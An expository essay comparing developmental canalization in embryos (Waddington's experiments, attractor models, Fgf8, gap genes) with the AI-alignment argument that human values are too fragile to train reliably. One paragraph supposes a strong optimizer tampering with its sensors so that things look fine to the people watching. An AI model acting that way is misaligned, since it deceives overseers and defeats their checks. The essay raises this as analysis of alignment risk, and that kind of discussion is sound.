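# How development reliably builds complex bodies, and whether training could stabilize values in the same way

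## The puzzle of reliable development and the argument about small targets

Canalization is the tendency of development to reach the same outcome despite genetic or environmental differences. The embryologist Conrad Waddington introduced the term in the 1940s. Members of a species come out much alike, although no two grow from quite the same genes under quite the same conditions. Developmental biologists want to know what buffers development against these differences and when that buffering fails. Their answers also bear on a dispute about artificial intelligence, in which some writers hold that human values are so intricate that any attempt to give them to a machine will probably get them wrong. A human body is also intricate, yet embryos reliably build one from a single cell with imprecise materials.

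*The human cell count and size distribution* (Hatton, Galbraith and colleagues, 2023) estimates that a 70-kilogram reference man has about 36 trillion cells, of roughly 400 types across 60 tissues. Some 29 trillion of these are red blood cells and platelets, which have no nucleus. The total is rough, since published counts for a single cell type commonly differ by a factor of two to four, but the regularity of the arrangement does not depend on it. *Arms and the Man* (Wolpert, 2010) gives the example of a person's two arms, which start as separate tiny buds in the embryo and grow for some 16 years with no known communication between them. They end up matching in length to about 0.2%, which is less than a millimetre and a half on a 70-centimetre arm.

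### Genes, environments and chance

A gene is a stretch of DNA that a cell can copy into RNA, in most well-known cases as a step towards building a protein. A cell that does this is said to express the gene. Almost all the nucleated cells in a body carry the same DNA, so a nerve cell differs from a muscle cell mainly in which genes it expresses, when, and how strongly. The control of gene expression is called gene regulation. Proteins do much of it by attaching to DNA near a gene and turning its expression up or down. Since genes also encode these proteins, genes regulate one another in networks. An organism's genotype is its inherited DNA sequence, and its phenotype is the observable traits it develops.

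Phenotypes vary for three kinds of reasons, one of which is genetic. A typical human genome differs from the standard reference sequence at about 4.1 to 5 million sites, according to 1000 Genomes Project data cited in *Mapping the inter- and intra-genic codon-usage landscape in Homo sapiens*. Each child also has some new mutations that neither parent inherited. *The average individual genome* reports a mean of 61 new small mutations per person, with a range from 30 to 113, based on 2,334 sets of parents and child. Usually only about one of these falls in a protein-coding part of the genome. Most people carry all these genetic differences without any visible departure from the ordinary body plan, but a single change in the wrong place can cause one. Jenkins (2024), in *How do stochastic processes and genetic threshold effects explain incomplete penetrance*, describes a group of genes in which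 a mutation in one of a person's two copies shortens the fingers or toes, while mutations in both copies also cause other abnormalities.

The environment, including temperature, nutrition and conditions in the womb, is another source of variation. In 1934 the geneticist Sewall Wright tried to explain why some guinea pigs in highly inbred strains had an extra toe while others of the same strain did not. Inbreeding had made the animals of a strain nearly identical genetically, so genes could not account for the difference. As Jenkins recounts, Wright looked mostly to the environment, particularly an animal's position in the uterus and its blood supply there. He also allowed for "the intangible sort of causes to which the word chance is applied".

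Chance affects development even when genes and environment are the same. *Isolating and quantifying the role of developmental noise in generating phenotypic variation* (Kiskowski, Glimm and colleagues, 2019) defines developmental noise as the variation that random events in cells and molecules produce when genotype and environment are both fixed. *Adaptive noise* gives the example of genetically identical fruit flies, which often differ measurably from each other. Part of the reason is that a cell has only two copies of most genes and sometimes few molecules of a given protein, and random fluctuations are proportionally larger when numbers are small. If a cell makes and destroys a protein's molecules independently and at random, and holds 100 of them on average, the count will typically differ from that average by about 10 (the square root of 100), or 10 per cent. With an average of 10,000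 molecules, the typical difference is only 1 per cent. The fluctuations in real cells are larger than this because cells tend to express genes in bursts.

The three sources overlap somewhat. *Systemic signalling and local effectors in developmental stability, body symmetry, and size* points out that noise can weaken a cell's ability to repair its DNA, and so create genetic differences between cells that began genetically identical. The division is still useful because a developing organism may cope well with one kind of disturbance and badly with another.

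The word robustness means little unless one specifies which feature persists and under what kind of disturbance. Canalization is robustness in development. In *Optimality as a framework for understanding developmental robustness*, Moghe, Hannezo and Hiiragi (2026) distinguish robustness from precision, which is how accurate and fine a pattern is under given conditions, and note that the two can vary independently. They describe an example from the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, in which six skin cells of the larva exchange signals that determine which of them will form the vulva and what part each will play. The resulting pattern is robust to changes in the genetic dose of the main signal within a measured range. Experimenters can vary the dose fourfold without changing the pattern, but errors appear outside that range.

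### The small-target argument

The argument about AI starts from complexity as well, but it arrives at pessimism. Its best-known source is a short essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In *Value is Fragile* (2009), Yudkowsky maintains that a future will contain almost nothing of worth unless the goals that shape it inherit human morality reliably and in detail. The essay leans on many earlier posts and does not lay out its steps. With those steps filled in, the argument runs roughly as follows:

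1. Human values are complex: they have many parts, and no short rule generates them.
2. A complex target takes many bits to specify, a bit being the answer to one yes-or-no question.
3. A process that gets some of those bits wrong misses the target.
4. A near miss may be very bad.

Therefore, an imprecise process for giving an AI system its values will probably lead to a very bad result.

The first premise concerns how far human values can be compressed. The information content of something, as used here, is the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, so a million repetitions of "AB" contain far less information than a million random letters. *Complexity of value* claims that human values have no algorithmically simple core, and contrasts them with questions of fact. A system that learns to answer some factual questions may find a general method that also works on much harder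 ones. On this view, moral questions share no comparable method, so good performance on a varied set of them is weak evidence about the next. Nobody knows how many bits it takes to specify human values, but *Kolomogorov complexity of human values* argues that, leaving aside history and social context, the upper limit is about the size of the human genome.

A small calculation shows how the second and third premises work together. Suppose the target takes 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, to specify, and a careful process sets each bit correctly 999 times in 1,000, with independent errors. The chance that all 8,000 bits are right is 0.999^8000, or about one in 3,000, so the process almost always misses the target despite its high accuracy on each bit.

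The fourth premise concerns whether such a failure matters, and Yudkowsky argues for it by example. A mind with nearly all of human value but without boredom might find the best possible experience and replay it until the end of time. A mind that valued the feelings people enjoy, but not the things those feelings are about, might feel that it had made a great discovery or helped a friend without doing either. Or a mind might make real discoveries with nobody conscious there to enjoy them, though Yudkowsky admits he does not know whether this is possible. He also responds to the objection that any intelligent mind would need something like boredom. He argues that a mind that wants only to maximize some quantity has reason to explore its options efficiently, then exploit the best one it has found for as long as it can. The human taste for novelty for its own sake is, in his view, a particular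 product of evolution. He claims that more than one possible single error would be fatal, but not that every error would be.

### Faces, and what happens under optimization

All of these examples delete something, which is the central point of the reply by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022), she observes that removing a whole component can ruin a thing that still tolerates small errors everywhere. Human faces are "fragile" in Yudkowsky's sense, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. Yet a machine-learning system trained on photographs almost never leaves out the nose, and Grace found hardly any plainly misshapen faces when she looked at computer-generated portraits. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, just as a person writing down human values from memory might leave out boredom, but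 systems that learn from data make different kinds of mistakes.

*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* makes the point more bluntly. Almost no possible programs produce fluent English, but deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, has produced language models that do, so it already hits some extremely small targets.

Grace adds that acceptable values span a range rather than a single point, because people's values differ, perhaps even after long reflection. An AI system whose values fell within that range would be no worse to have in charge than a human stranger. In her earlier post *But exactly how complex and fragile*, she also questions the assumption that the first attempt is final. If AI systems gain influence slowly enough for people to correct them, the outcome depends on how quickly people correct them relative to how quickly their influence grows.

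The usual answer to the comparison with faces is that a model can produce typical examples reliably and still fail under strong optimization. A face generator draws samples that resemble its training data. A system that acts on values may instead search for whatever scores highest by its own standard, and the result may be very different from anything in the data. For example, image classifiers recognize ordinary faces very well, but a search for the image that a classifier scores as most face-like can end in a pattern that no person would take for a face.

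Let U(s) be the true value of an outcome s, and let V(s) be the value the system has learned to assign to it. Suppose the two never differ by more than a small amount ε for any outcome. If the system picks the outcome that maximizes V, the true value of its choice falls short of the best possible by at most 2ε, because it can overrate its own choice by at most ε and underrate the best one by at most ε. Under that condition, Grace is right that small errors stay small however hard the system optimizes. But training checks V only on the cases that come up in training. V may be nearly perfect there and badly wrong elsewhere, for instance when the system has tampered with its sensors so that everything looks fine to the people watching. A strong optimizer will tend to find such cases, because it searches for outcomes with a high V, and a large overestimate makes V high.

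Joe Carlsmith gives a general version of this worry in an essay from the series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. Two standards may agree over a limited range of outcomes but disagree over a much larger one, so that the best outcome by the learned standard is no better than a random one by the true standard. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, because it still needs an account of when and why the agreement breaks down. He also notes that, without limits, the argument applies to people as well as machines. Some of his own friends, for example, would accept a future of endlessly repeated bliss. If every small difference in values were fatal under optimization, most humans would be catastrophic by each other's standards.

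It also doesn't follow that AI systems must work as maximizers. Image generators don't produce faces by pushing a score for face-likeness as high as possible, which is much of the reason the faces look normal, and a system could choose its actions in a similar way. Critics answer that the most valuable tasks are ones nobody has done yet, where typical behaviour is not enough. Many of them also grant that a capable system will *understand* human values, and doubt only that training will make it act on them. So the comparison with faces seriously weakens the examples behind premise 4, at least where learning from data replaces writing by hand. It does much less to weaken the worry about optimization, which also supports that premise.

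### What embryos could add

Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025) compares pursuing a very good future to sailing to an uninhabited island. The crew's chances of reaching it depend on the island's size and distance, and on how well the ship's navigation works. The small-target argument covers the island in detail, but it assumes, mostly implicitly, that navigation errors are independent and that nothing corrects them.

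Redundancy greatly improves the odds in the earlier calculation, even though the target stays just as complex and each component just as unreliable. The target was 8,000 bits, with an error rate of one in 1,000. If the process stores every bit in three copies and goes with the majority, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two of its copies do, which happens about three times in a million. The chance of getting all 8,000 bits right rises from one in 3,000 to nearly 98%. With five copies, the chance of getting any of them wrong falls below one in 12,000.

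Embryos do not take votes among copies of a blueprint, and the example does not explain how they develop, but it clarifies what their reliability could show. If bodies are complex and noisy parts build them reliably, then the information content of an outcome does not by itself determine how often a process fails to produce it. An argument that training will probably miss human values because they are complex therefore also needs a premise about the training process.

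This modest conclusion does not make complexity harmless. Moghe and colleagues note that more elaborate patterns are typically harder to reproduce consistently, so an increase in complexity may well require better machinery. The conclusion also concerns only whether a process reaches its usual outcome, not whether that outcome is good. Majority voting protects a wrong message just as well as a right one. Natural selection has had a very long time to shape the outcomes of embryonic development, but the people who train an AI system have to get the outcome right themselves.

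The remaining questions are what makes development reliable, and whether AI training shares any of those causes or merely resembles development in starting with something simple and ending with something complicated.

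## Canalization: Waddington's idea and how it is measured

Waddington (1942), in *Canalization of Development and the Inheritance of Acquired Characters*, proposed that natural selection adjusts development to reach "one definite end-result regardless of minor variations in conditions". Waddington (1953), in *Genetic Assimilation of an Acquired Character*, made explicit that these variations can be genetic as well as environmental. He expected the buffering to hold only against minor disturbances. He also presumed that natural selection had produced it, whereas current definitions leave the cause open.

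Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a slope of branching valleys, which he called the epigenetic landscape. Distance down the slope represents time, and the ball's sideways position represents the state of the developing tissue. Where a valley forks, the tissue can become one thing or another. After a small push, the ball runs up the valley wall and rolls back to the floor, sooner if the wall is steep. A push that carries it over a ridge sends it into a different valley, where it may end as a different organ. Today "epigenetic" usually refers to inheritance by means other than DNA sequence, but Waddington meant only the coordinated working of genes during development. He gave no equations for the landscape, but mathematically a valley floor is an attractor, a path to which a system returns after small disturbances.

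Because the valley floor slopes, a displaced ball rejoins the path further down from where it was pushed. Waddington called this return to the path homeorhesis, and the path itself a chreod. Mitteroecker and Stansfield (2021), in *A model of developmental canalization, applied to human cranial form*, give the example of catch-up growth. A child whose growth has slowed during malnutrition often grows unusually fast afterwards, towards the height they would otherwise have reached by then. Nobody knows whether the body encodes a target path or whether the path is just a by-product of how growth works.

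### Canalization and similar notions

Plasticity is a trait's systematic response to the environment. In *The effect of mutational robustness on the evolvability of multicellular organisms*, Jiang, Kreitman and Reinitz (2023) put plastic and canalized traits at opposite ends of a single spectrum of sensitivity. Some cases are hard to place on that spectrum. In many turtles, the temperature of the egg determines the hatchling's sex, but either sex develops a normal body, so sex is plastic while the anatomy of each sex is canalized. In Waddington's landscape, temperature determines which valley the ball enters but has little effect on its course after that. Catch-up growth is also hard to place, because a child's growth rate has to respond to circumstances in order to keep adult height stable.

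Homeostasis keeps a physiological state constant, as when the body holds its temperature near 37 °C. Homeorhesis returns a system to a path, so the two differ only while the state is still changing along that path. If a surgeon removes part of an adult's liver, the rest grows back to roughly the old size, which we could equally well call a return to a state or to a path. In a child, the liver must also keep pace with a growing body, so only the second description fits. Sato (2018), in *Chaperones, Canalization, and Evolution of Animal Forms*, notes that Waddington also distinguished canalization from "genetic homeostasis", in which a population's gene frequencies stay constant.

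Developmental stability is the buffering of developmental noise, though usage varies, and Jiang and colleagues count resistance to noise as part of canalization. Even with separate definitions, it can be hard to know which one applies, because different causes can produce the same trait. If some of Wright's inbred guinea pigs grew an extra toe because of their position in the uterus, their development was poorly canalized against an environmental difference, but if the same toe arose by chance, their development was unstable.

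Development can be very precise under fixed conditions and still be poorly canalized. In *Selection for developmental canalisation*, Waddington and Robertson raised half of each stock of fly larvae at 25 °C, moved the other half to 18 °C after 48 hours, and counted the facets in the adults' eyes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that stock A averages 500 facets at one temperature and 600 at the other, with a typical deviation of 5 at each, while stock B averages 550 at both temperatures with a typical deviation of 50. Stock A is much more precise at each temperature, but stock B is better canalized against temperature. Mixing the flies from the two temperatures before counting would hide this difference, because the typical deviation would be about 50 in both stocks.

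### Genetic assimilation

Waddington also suggested in the 1942 paper that if animals develop a useful trait in response to unusual conditions, selection might canalize its development until the trait appears even under ordinary conditions. He later called this genetic assimilation and tested it on the fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster*.

Waddington started with a wild strain of flies from Edinburgh whose wings have a short vein, the posterior crossvein, joining two long ones. Under normal conditions, every fly had an intact crossvein. When he heated pupae to 40 °C for four hours, about a third became adults with a gap in this vein or no vein, and he classed these as crossveinless. He then bred two lines, heating the pupae in every generation. He bred the upward line only from crossveinless flies and the downward line only from flies whose veins had stayed normal.

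| Generation | Crossveinless after heating, upward line | Crossveinless after heating, downward line |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 33.8% | 33.8% |
| 3 | 22.6% | 15.7% |
| 5 | 62.2% | 34.1% |
| 14 | 78.8% | 7.7% |
| 16 | 84.9% | 6.7% |
| 23 | 96.7% | 13.6% |

The jump in generation 5 is partly an artefact. Waddington had found that heat worked best on pupae aged 21 to 23 hours and began treating only those, which raised the figure in both lines. He could not explain why the downward line rebounded after generation 16, reaching 27% before it fell again.

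In each generation he also let some pupae of the upward line develop without heat. These flies were all normal until generation 14, when a few crossveinless ones appeared. By generation 16, 1 to 2% of the unheated flies were crossveinless. Waddington bred from these and obtained four lines in which 67 to 95% of flies were crossveinless at an ordinary 25 °C. At 18 °C, 99 or 100% were, which is surprising because the trait had first appeared in response to heat. The original strain still produced no crossveinless flies at either temperature.

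In 1956 Waddington published a similar experiment on a more drastic change. A fruit fly has two small balancing organs, called halteres, behind its single pair of wings. Some embryos exposed to ether vapour develop enlarged halteres that resemble a second pair of wings, much like those of bithorax mutants. Waddington treated each generation with ether and bred from the flies with this trait. Wing-like halteres appeared among untreated flies in fewer than 30 generations, according to the review *Inheritance of Acquired Traits in Insects and Other Animals*. Gibson and Hogness repeated the experiment in 1996 with a stock bred to stay genetically varied. They exposed three-hour-old embryos to ether for ten minutes and found that selection had favoured particular variants of *Ultrabithorax*, the gene in which mutations produce bithorax flies.

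### Why the flies did not inherit an acquired character

Selection explains these results better than the inheritance of acquired characters, the old idea that a change an animal undergoes during its life can pass to its offspring. Waddington heated both lines in every generation but chose different kinds of flies to breed in each. If heating the parents had made the offspring crossveinless, it should have done so in both lines, but unheated flies of the downward line had no crossvein defects.

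Nanjundiah (2010), in *C H Waddington, Canalisation and Genetic Assimilation*, describes an even clearer version of the bithorax experiment. Waddington split each family of flies into two sets and treated only one. He used the treated flies to identify the families that responded most strongly, then bred only from the untreated siblings in those families. The four-winged form still came to breed true, in a line of flies that had never been treated. Cattle breeders do something similar when they choose bulls by their sisters' milk yield.

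Waddington concluded that the original strain already contained the necessary gene variants, scattered among different flies, and that selection brought them together. His crosses pointed to many genes, on more than one chromosome. If new mutations were responsible, they would have had to occur in all of these genes, each in a fair number of flies at once, to spread so quickly through such large populations. He also reported that attempts to start from inbred lines, whose members differ little genetically, had failed. Noble, in *Conrad Waddington and the origin of epigenetics*, quotes this result and accepts the explanation, but thinks Waddington should count as a Lamarckian because a trait first induced by the environment became hereditary. Noble proposes no different mechanism, so the disagreement is only about the word "Lamarckian".

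Later work has mostly supported Waddington's account. In *A mechanistic basis for genetic assimilation in natural fly populations*, Sabarís, Schuettengruber and colleagues (2025) heated pupae and selected for extra wing veins. In a population they had mixed from four inbred lines, extra veins persisted without heat from the eighth generation onwards. When the four lines were tested separately, one assimilated the trait, one never did, and two died out after three generations of heating. Sabarís and colleagues attribute the change to variants already present in the DNA that regulates genes. They also bred flies with extra veins by selection alone, without any heating. New mutations can contribute too, as Fanti, Piacentini and colleagues found in a 2017 repeat of Waddington's experiment, described on the blog Genes to Genomes. Such mutations would add variation, but selection would still determine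 which variants spread. Waddington himself pointed out that there was no reason to think a missing crossvein helps a fly withstand heat. He had picked it from several abnormalities that the heat produced.

A threshold is enough to explain how the variation stayed hidden. Suppose many genes each push a fly slightly towards or away from a broken vein, and the vein breaks once the total push passes some level. Suppose also that heating pushes every fly the same distance towards that level. Without heat, nearly all flies fall well short of it and look alike whatever variants they carry. Heating brings them close enough that their genetic differences affect which ones cross it. Breeding from the flies that cross then shifts the population towards the threshold, until some flies cross it without heat.

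The figures fit this model quite well. If the totals follow a bell curve of constant width, the results for generation 16 (85% crossveinless with heat, 1 to 2% without) imply that heating shifted the totals by slightly more than three standard deviations. If heating shifted the original strain by the same amount, between about one in 500 and one in 10,000 of its unheated flies would have been crossveinless, few enough to go unnoticed. The range is wide mainly because Waddington changed the timing of the heating partway through the experiment.

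Waddington also believed that selection had begun to canalize the crossveinless wing, making it a stable outcome in its own right, but the evidence for this is much weaker. When he counted again after seven or eight more generations, 23% of the flies in one of his four successful lines had normal wings, and the rest ranged from a small gap in the vein to its complete absence. The original strain had been far more uniform. He also looked for a division between genes that switch development onto the new path and genes that stabilize that path, but found little sign of one. The experiments show that a population that looks uniform can hold a great deal of inherited variation, but they leave open whether selection can quickly canalize a new trait.

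### Canalization as low sensitivity

For traits that vary by degrees, biologists usually work with variance, the average squared difference from the mean. *Developmental nonlinearity drives phenotypic robustness* (Green, Fish and colleagues, 2017) defines canalization, following Wagner and colleagues, as the suppression of variation among individuals through insensitivity to genetic or environmental effects. Canalization in this sense concerns how strongly genetic or environmental differences affect the trait, rather than how large those differences are.

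House mice, for example, typically have 19 whiskers of a certain type, but Jiang and colleagues cite work on a mutant called *Tabby* in which the number varies. Similarly, the number of certain bristles on a fruit fly's back varies in a mutant called *scute* but not in normal flies. This suggests that normal animals also carry genetic differences that could affect these traits, and that their development is insensitive to them. A constant number alone wouldn't show that a trait is canalized, because the animals might not differ in any gene that affects it.

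Sensitivity has a simple mathematical form. Let a trait P depend on some cause x, such as the amount of a signalling protein, so that P = f(x). If x changes by a small amount δ, P changes by about f′(x)δ, where f′(x) is the slope of the curve at that point. Squaring these changes and averaging them over a population gives

Var(P) ≈ f′(x)² Var(x),

with the slope taken at the average x. On a flat stretch of the curve, individuals can differ considerably in x and hardly at all in P. On a steep stretch, the same differences in x produce large differences in P. The approximation works for small variations and becomes unreliable where the curve bends sharply.

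The function f(x) = x/(x + 0.1) gives the fraction of a cell's receptors that a signal occupies when its concentration is x. The fraction rises steeply at first and levels off as the receptors fill up. At x = 1 it is 0.91, and halving x lowers it to 0.83, a loss of about 8%. At x = 0.1 it is 0.5, and halving x lowers it to 0.33, a loss of a third. The slope is 0.083 at x = 1 and 2.5 at x = 0.1, about 30 times as steep, so the same variance in x produces roughly 900 times as much variance in the fraction there. The fraction is insensitive to changes in x at high concentrations because the receptors are nearly full, not because anything in the system detects or corrects errors.

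### Fgf8 and the shape of the face

Such a simple rule might not apply to a face, which develops through thousands of interacting processes. Green and colleagues tested the rule in mice by varying the dose of *Fgf8*, a gene for a signalling protein that the face needs to form. They combined several altered versions of the gene to produce nine genotypes, whose average *Fgf8* expression in the embryo's head ranged from 14% to 110% of the normal level. They scanned 156 embryos at ten and a half days and 187 newborns, and measured shape by marking 38 points on each embryo's face and 76 on each newborn's skull.

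Average face shape hardly changed until the dose fell below about 40% of normal, and then it changed sharply. The variance in shape among mice of the same genotype also showed no detectable change down to 40% and rose steeply below it. Green and colleagues' fitted curve for the newborns is about 14 times as steep at 20% of the normal dose as at 40%, so by the formula a given variance in *Fgf8* should produce nearly 200 times as much variance in shape at the lower dose.

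Green and colleagues tested whether variance rose because low *Fgf8* made the expression of other genes less consistent, so that individuals differed more in the causes themselves. They found no detectable difference between genotypes in the variance of *Fgf8* expression or in how consistently individuals expressed their other genes. Some genotypes had as few as two expression samples, so the study could have missed moderate differences. Still, the simplest reading is that *Fgf8* expression varied about equally within every genotype, and that this variation had much larger effects where the dose was low.

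Embryos that lost *Fgf8* only in their outer layer of cells, starting about a day before the scan, did not yet show the expected rise in variance, though newborns of the same type did. Most newborns with the lowest *Fgf8* dose were too deformed to measure, so the newborn variances exclude them. Among newborns, the fitted curve accounts for 84% of the variance in a single score designed to track the gene's effect, but *Fgf8* level accounts for only about 16% of the variation in overall face shape.

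The result helps explain why studies have found many genes behind ordinary differences in face shape, but not *Fgf8* or other genes essential for building a face. If the normal dose sits on a flat part of the curve, people or mice can carry variants that change the dose substantially without any visible effect. Like the variants in Waddington's flies, these would be cryptic genetic variation, inherited differences that stay invisible until a mutation or an unusual environment exposes them. The *Fgf8* curve can hide them without a dedicated buffering protein such as Hsp90, though Green and colleagues do not rule out that such proteins also contribute.

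### What a fall in variance can mean

Most studies of canalization compare the variance of a trait between groups. Lower variance in one group may mean that its development is less sensitive to genetic and environmental differences, but it may also mean that the group had fewer of those differences. Inbred mice raised in identical cages would probably be more uniform than wild mice even if their development were buffered no better.

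The scale of measurement also matters. Elephants vary far more in weight than mice do when measured in kilograms, but they may vary no more when measured as a percentage of the average. In the receptor example, variance in P was about 900 times as great at the low concentration, assuming x varied by the same absolute amount at both. If x instead varies by 10% of its average at each, the ratio drops to about nine. Sato suggests identifying canalization by a decrease in variance without a change in the average, which would exclude most effects of scale. But this is too strict for cases like *Fgf8*, where moving along a curve changes the average and the variance together.

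Following the same individuals over time gives more information. Mitteroecker and Stansfield suppose that at each step a growing individual makes up a fraction θ of its deviation d from its own target path, while new disturbances ε push it off again:

d(next) = (1 − θ) d(now) + ε.

Here θ is the strength of canalization. If θ stays constant, the variance of the deviations settles at Var(ε)/(2θ − θ²). Raising θ from 0.2 to 0.5 roughly halves this variance, and so does halving the variance of the disturbances. Researchers could not distinguish these two causes from a single survey of adults, but in principle they could from repeated measurements, because only a higher θ makes individuals return to their paths faster.

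Mitteroecker and Stansfield applied this approach to repeated measurements of growing children and found that the variance in the overall size of the skull and face fell by half during the first five years and rose again during puberty. The size of the frontal sinuses, air-filled spaces in the forehead, showed no sign of canalization. Researchers cannot observe a child's target path directly, and if children have different targets, the estimate of θ will be too low. Measurement error makes the estimate too high, because a child whose head is measured as too large will seem to grow less before the next measurement. Differences in timing can also be mistaken for canalization. If children begin a growth spurt at different ages, their sizes first spread apart and then come together again, even if nothing has corrected their growth.

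## Attractors and basins in developing systems

Comparing variance can show that development is canalized, but not what brings a displaced embryo back to its path. To study that, biologists model how genes affect one another and work out where the system goes from different starting points. The model's state is the level of every gene product at a given moment, and its update rule gives the next state from the current one.

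In the simplest models, Boolean networks, each gene is either on or off, so a network of n genes has 2ⁿ possible states. If all the genes update together, each state x leads to exactly one next state, F(x). The network must eventually return to an earlier state, and from then on it repeats itself. The state or cycle it ends up in is an attractor, and all the states that lead there make up its basin of attraction. In the usual biological interpretation, described in *Canalization as a stabilizing principle of gene regulatory networks* (Kadelka, 2026), each attractor corresponds to a cell type with its own stable pattern of gene expression.

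### A switch made of two genes

Take two genes, A and B, that repress each other, so that each is on at the next step only if the other is off now. The network has four states:

| Present state | Next, if both update | Next, if only A updates | Next, if only B updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| A on, B off | no change | no change | no change |
| A off, B on | no change | no change | no change |
| both on | both off | A off, B on | A on, B off |
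| both off | both on | A on, B off | A off, B on |

The two states with exactly one gene on are stable. When both genes update together, the network can alternate forever between the other two states, but that cycle depends on perfect timing, which real cells lack. If only one gene updates at a time, the cycle disappears and the network soon settles into one of the stable states.

Suppose a cell rests with A on and B off, and A turns off by chance. If A updates next, it turns back on, because nothing is repressing it. If B updates next, it turns on and keeps A off. If the error is instead that B turns on, the cell recovers if B updates next and flips to the other stable state if A does. So the switch repairs a single error only when the disturbed gene updates first. It never repairs a simultaneous change in both genes, because that puts the cell directly into the other stable state. Marques-Pita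 and Rocha (2013) note in *Canalization and control in automata networks* that, under this kind of updating, the same starting state can lead to different attractors, each with some probability.

An on/off model probably makes the switch look more fragile than it is, because it has no small errors. In *Environmental and cell-cell signaling shape developmental trajectories across morphogenetic landscapes*, Hareesh and Sinha (2026) use a version in which the levels vary continuously. Without noise or outside signals, and in units that make the maximum level 1, it becomes

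dA/dt = K²/(K² + B²) − A

dB/dt = K²/(K² + A²) − B.

The first term in each equation is production, which falls as the other gene's product builds up, and the second is breakdown. K is the level of repressor that halves production, so a low K means strong repression. With K = 0.4, the cell has two stable states, one with A at 0.8 and B at 0.2, and one with the levels reversed. When B is 0.2, for example, production of A is 0.16/(0.16 + 0.04) = 0.8, which balances its breakdown. The line A = B separates the two basins. If a disturbance cuts A from 0.8 to 0.3 while B stays at 0.2, the cell returns to its original state, but if it cuts A to 0.1, the cell moves to the other stable state.

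The attractors also persist under moderate changes to the update rule, such as those a mutation might cause. The two levels in a stable state are (1 ± √(1 − 4K²))/2, so raising K by 10% only moves the higher level to 0.74, and lowering it by 10% only moves that level to 0.85. At K = 0.5, however, the two attractors merge, and above that the cell has a single stable state with equal levels of A and B. A change in the number or stability of a system's attractors is called a bifurcation.

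Bifurcations let a brief signal have a lasting effect. If the signal removes the attractor that a cell occupies, the cell moves to another one and may stay there after the signal has gone. This dependence on past states is called hysteresis. *From genes to patterns* (Kadiyala, Sprinzak and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of thale cress, in which a long cold spell switches off a gene that blocks flowering. The plant's cells retain the change, so it can flower when the season is right.

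### Rules that one input can settle

Most genes have more than one regulator. Stuart Kauffman, who introduced Boolean networks in 1969, later called an update rule canalizing if at least one of its inputs has a value that determines the output regardless of the other inputs. For example, suppose a gene turns on if protein 1 is present, or if proteins 2 and 3 are both present. If protein 1 is present, the gene is on regardless of the other two. If protein 1 is absent, the absence of either protein 2 or protein 3 keeps the gene off. This rule is also *nested* canalizing, which means that the inputs can be ordered so that each has a value that determines the output when the earlier ones haven't. By contrast, a gene that turns on when exactly one of two proteins is present has no canalizing input, because its output always depends on both.

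Canalizing rules limit how far errors spread. If each gene has k inputs, each gene also affects k others on average. With rules drawn at random, flipping one input changes the output half the time, so one error becomes k/2 errors on average at the next step, or 2.5 when k = 5. In a nested canalizing rule, flipping the first input also changes the output half the time on average, but the second input matters only when the first has not settled the output, so flipping it changes the output only a quarter of the time. With five inputs, the probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/16, which add up to 1. *The Influence of Canalization on the Robustness of Boolean Networks* (Kadelka, Kuipers and Laubenbacher, 2016) proves that the sum is 1 for any number of inputs. One error in such a network therefore leads to one error on average at the next step, however densely the genes are connected.

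Only about 5% of all possible rules with four inputs are canalizing, and about three in 10,000 of those with five. Yet Kadelka reports that 122 published models of real gene networks consist almost entirely of canalizing rules, mostly nested ones, with an excess of the least sensitive kinds. Networks with canalizing rules also have fewer attractors and shorter cycles than networks with random rules. Canalizing rules may be somewhat overrepresented in the models, since some modellers assume them when they reconstruct a network from limited data. The formal term describes how a single gene responds to its inputs, whereas Waddington was concerned with whether the whole system reaches its usual outcome. Few experiments have tested how well the first predicts the second.

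Attractors are less stable than their basins, a complication that Kadelka's group calls the coherence gap. The coherence of a state is the fraction of single-gene changes that leave its eventual attractor the same. Researchers used to average this over all states, although cells spend most of their lives at attractors. *Attractors are less stable than their basins* (Bavisetty, Wheeler and Kadelka, 2025) measured the coherence of attractors separately.

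One of their examples has three genes. Gene 1 turns on if any of the three is on, gene 2 turns on if gene 1 is on together with gene 2 or gene 3, and gene 3 turns on only if all three are off. If 1 means on and 0 means off, the network goes from 000 to 001, then to 100, where it stays. An error that flips any one gene at 000 still leads to 100. But at 100, two of the three possible flips send the network to its other attractor, 110. The mature state is therefore easier to disturb than an earlier state on the way to it.

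The effect is much smaller in models of real networks. Bavisetty and colleagues found that across 95 of these models, average coherence was 0.853 for whole basins and 0.825 for attractors, on a scale where randomly scattered basins would score 0.5. They also simulated networks with three inputs per gene. Both scores were about 0.6 without canalizing rules, and rose to about 0.75 for basins and 0.69 for attractors with nested canalizing rules. Canalization therefore stabilized the attractors, but less than it stabilized the states leading to them.

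Bavisetty and colleagues attribute the gap to bias, meaning that a strongly canalizing rule gives the same output for most inputs. Many genes therefore probably end up in the same state in every attractor. The attractors then differ in only a few genes, and a small change can move the network from one to another. If real cells behave this way, fully mature cells should be easier to convert into another type than cells partway through development. Nobody has yet tested this prediction directly, and the calculations assume that all genes update at the same time. The gap matters only where a cell has more than one attractor with a sizeable basin.

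### Gap genes in the fruit fly

The best-studied evidence that attractors narrow variation in a real embryo comes from the fruit fly's gap genes, which divide the early embryo into broad regions. The mother supplies a protein called Bicoid, which is most concentrated at the front of the egg and fades towards the back. If a gap gene called *hunchback* simply turned off wherever Bicoid fell below a fixed concentration, each embryo's error in Bicoid would carry over directly into its body plan.

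Surkova, Spirov and colleagues (2009), in *Canalization of Gene Expression in the Drosophila Blastoderm*, measured Bicoid in 88 embryos. The position where it crossed the relevant concentration had a standard deviation of 4.6% of the egg's length, but the *hunchback* border varied by only 1.0%. They then built a model of four gap genes that regulate one another, fitted it to average expression levels, and ran it once with each embryo's Bicoid profile. The model's border varied by 1.3%. When they switched off the other gap genes' effects on *hunchback*, this rose to 4.3%, nearly as high as for Bicoid. In the model, two of these genes, *Krüppel* and *knirps*, hold the border in place, and the border varied more in mutant embryos that lacked both.

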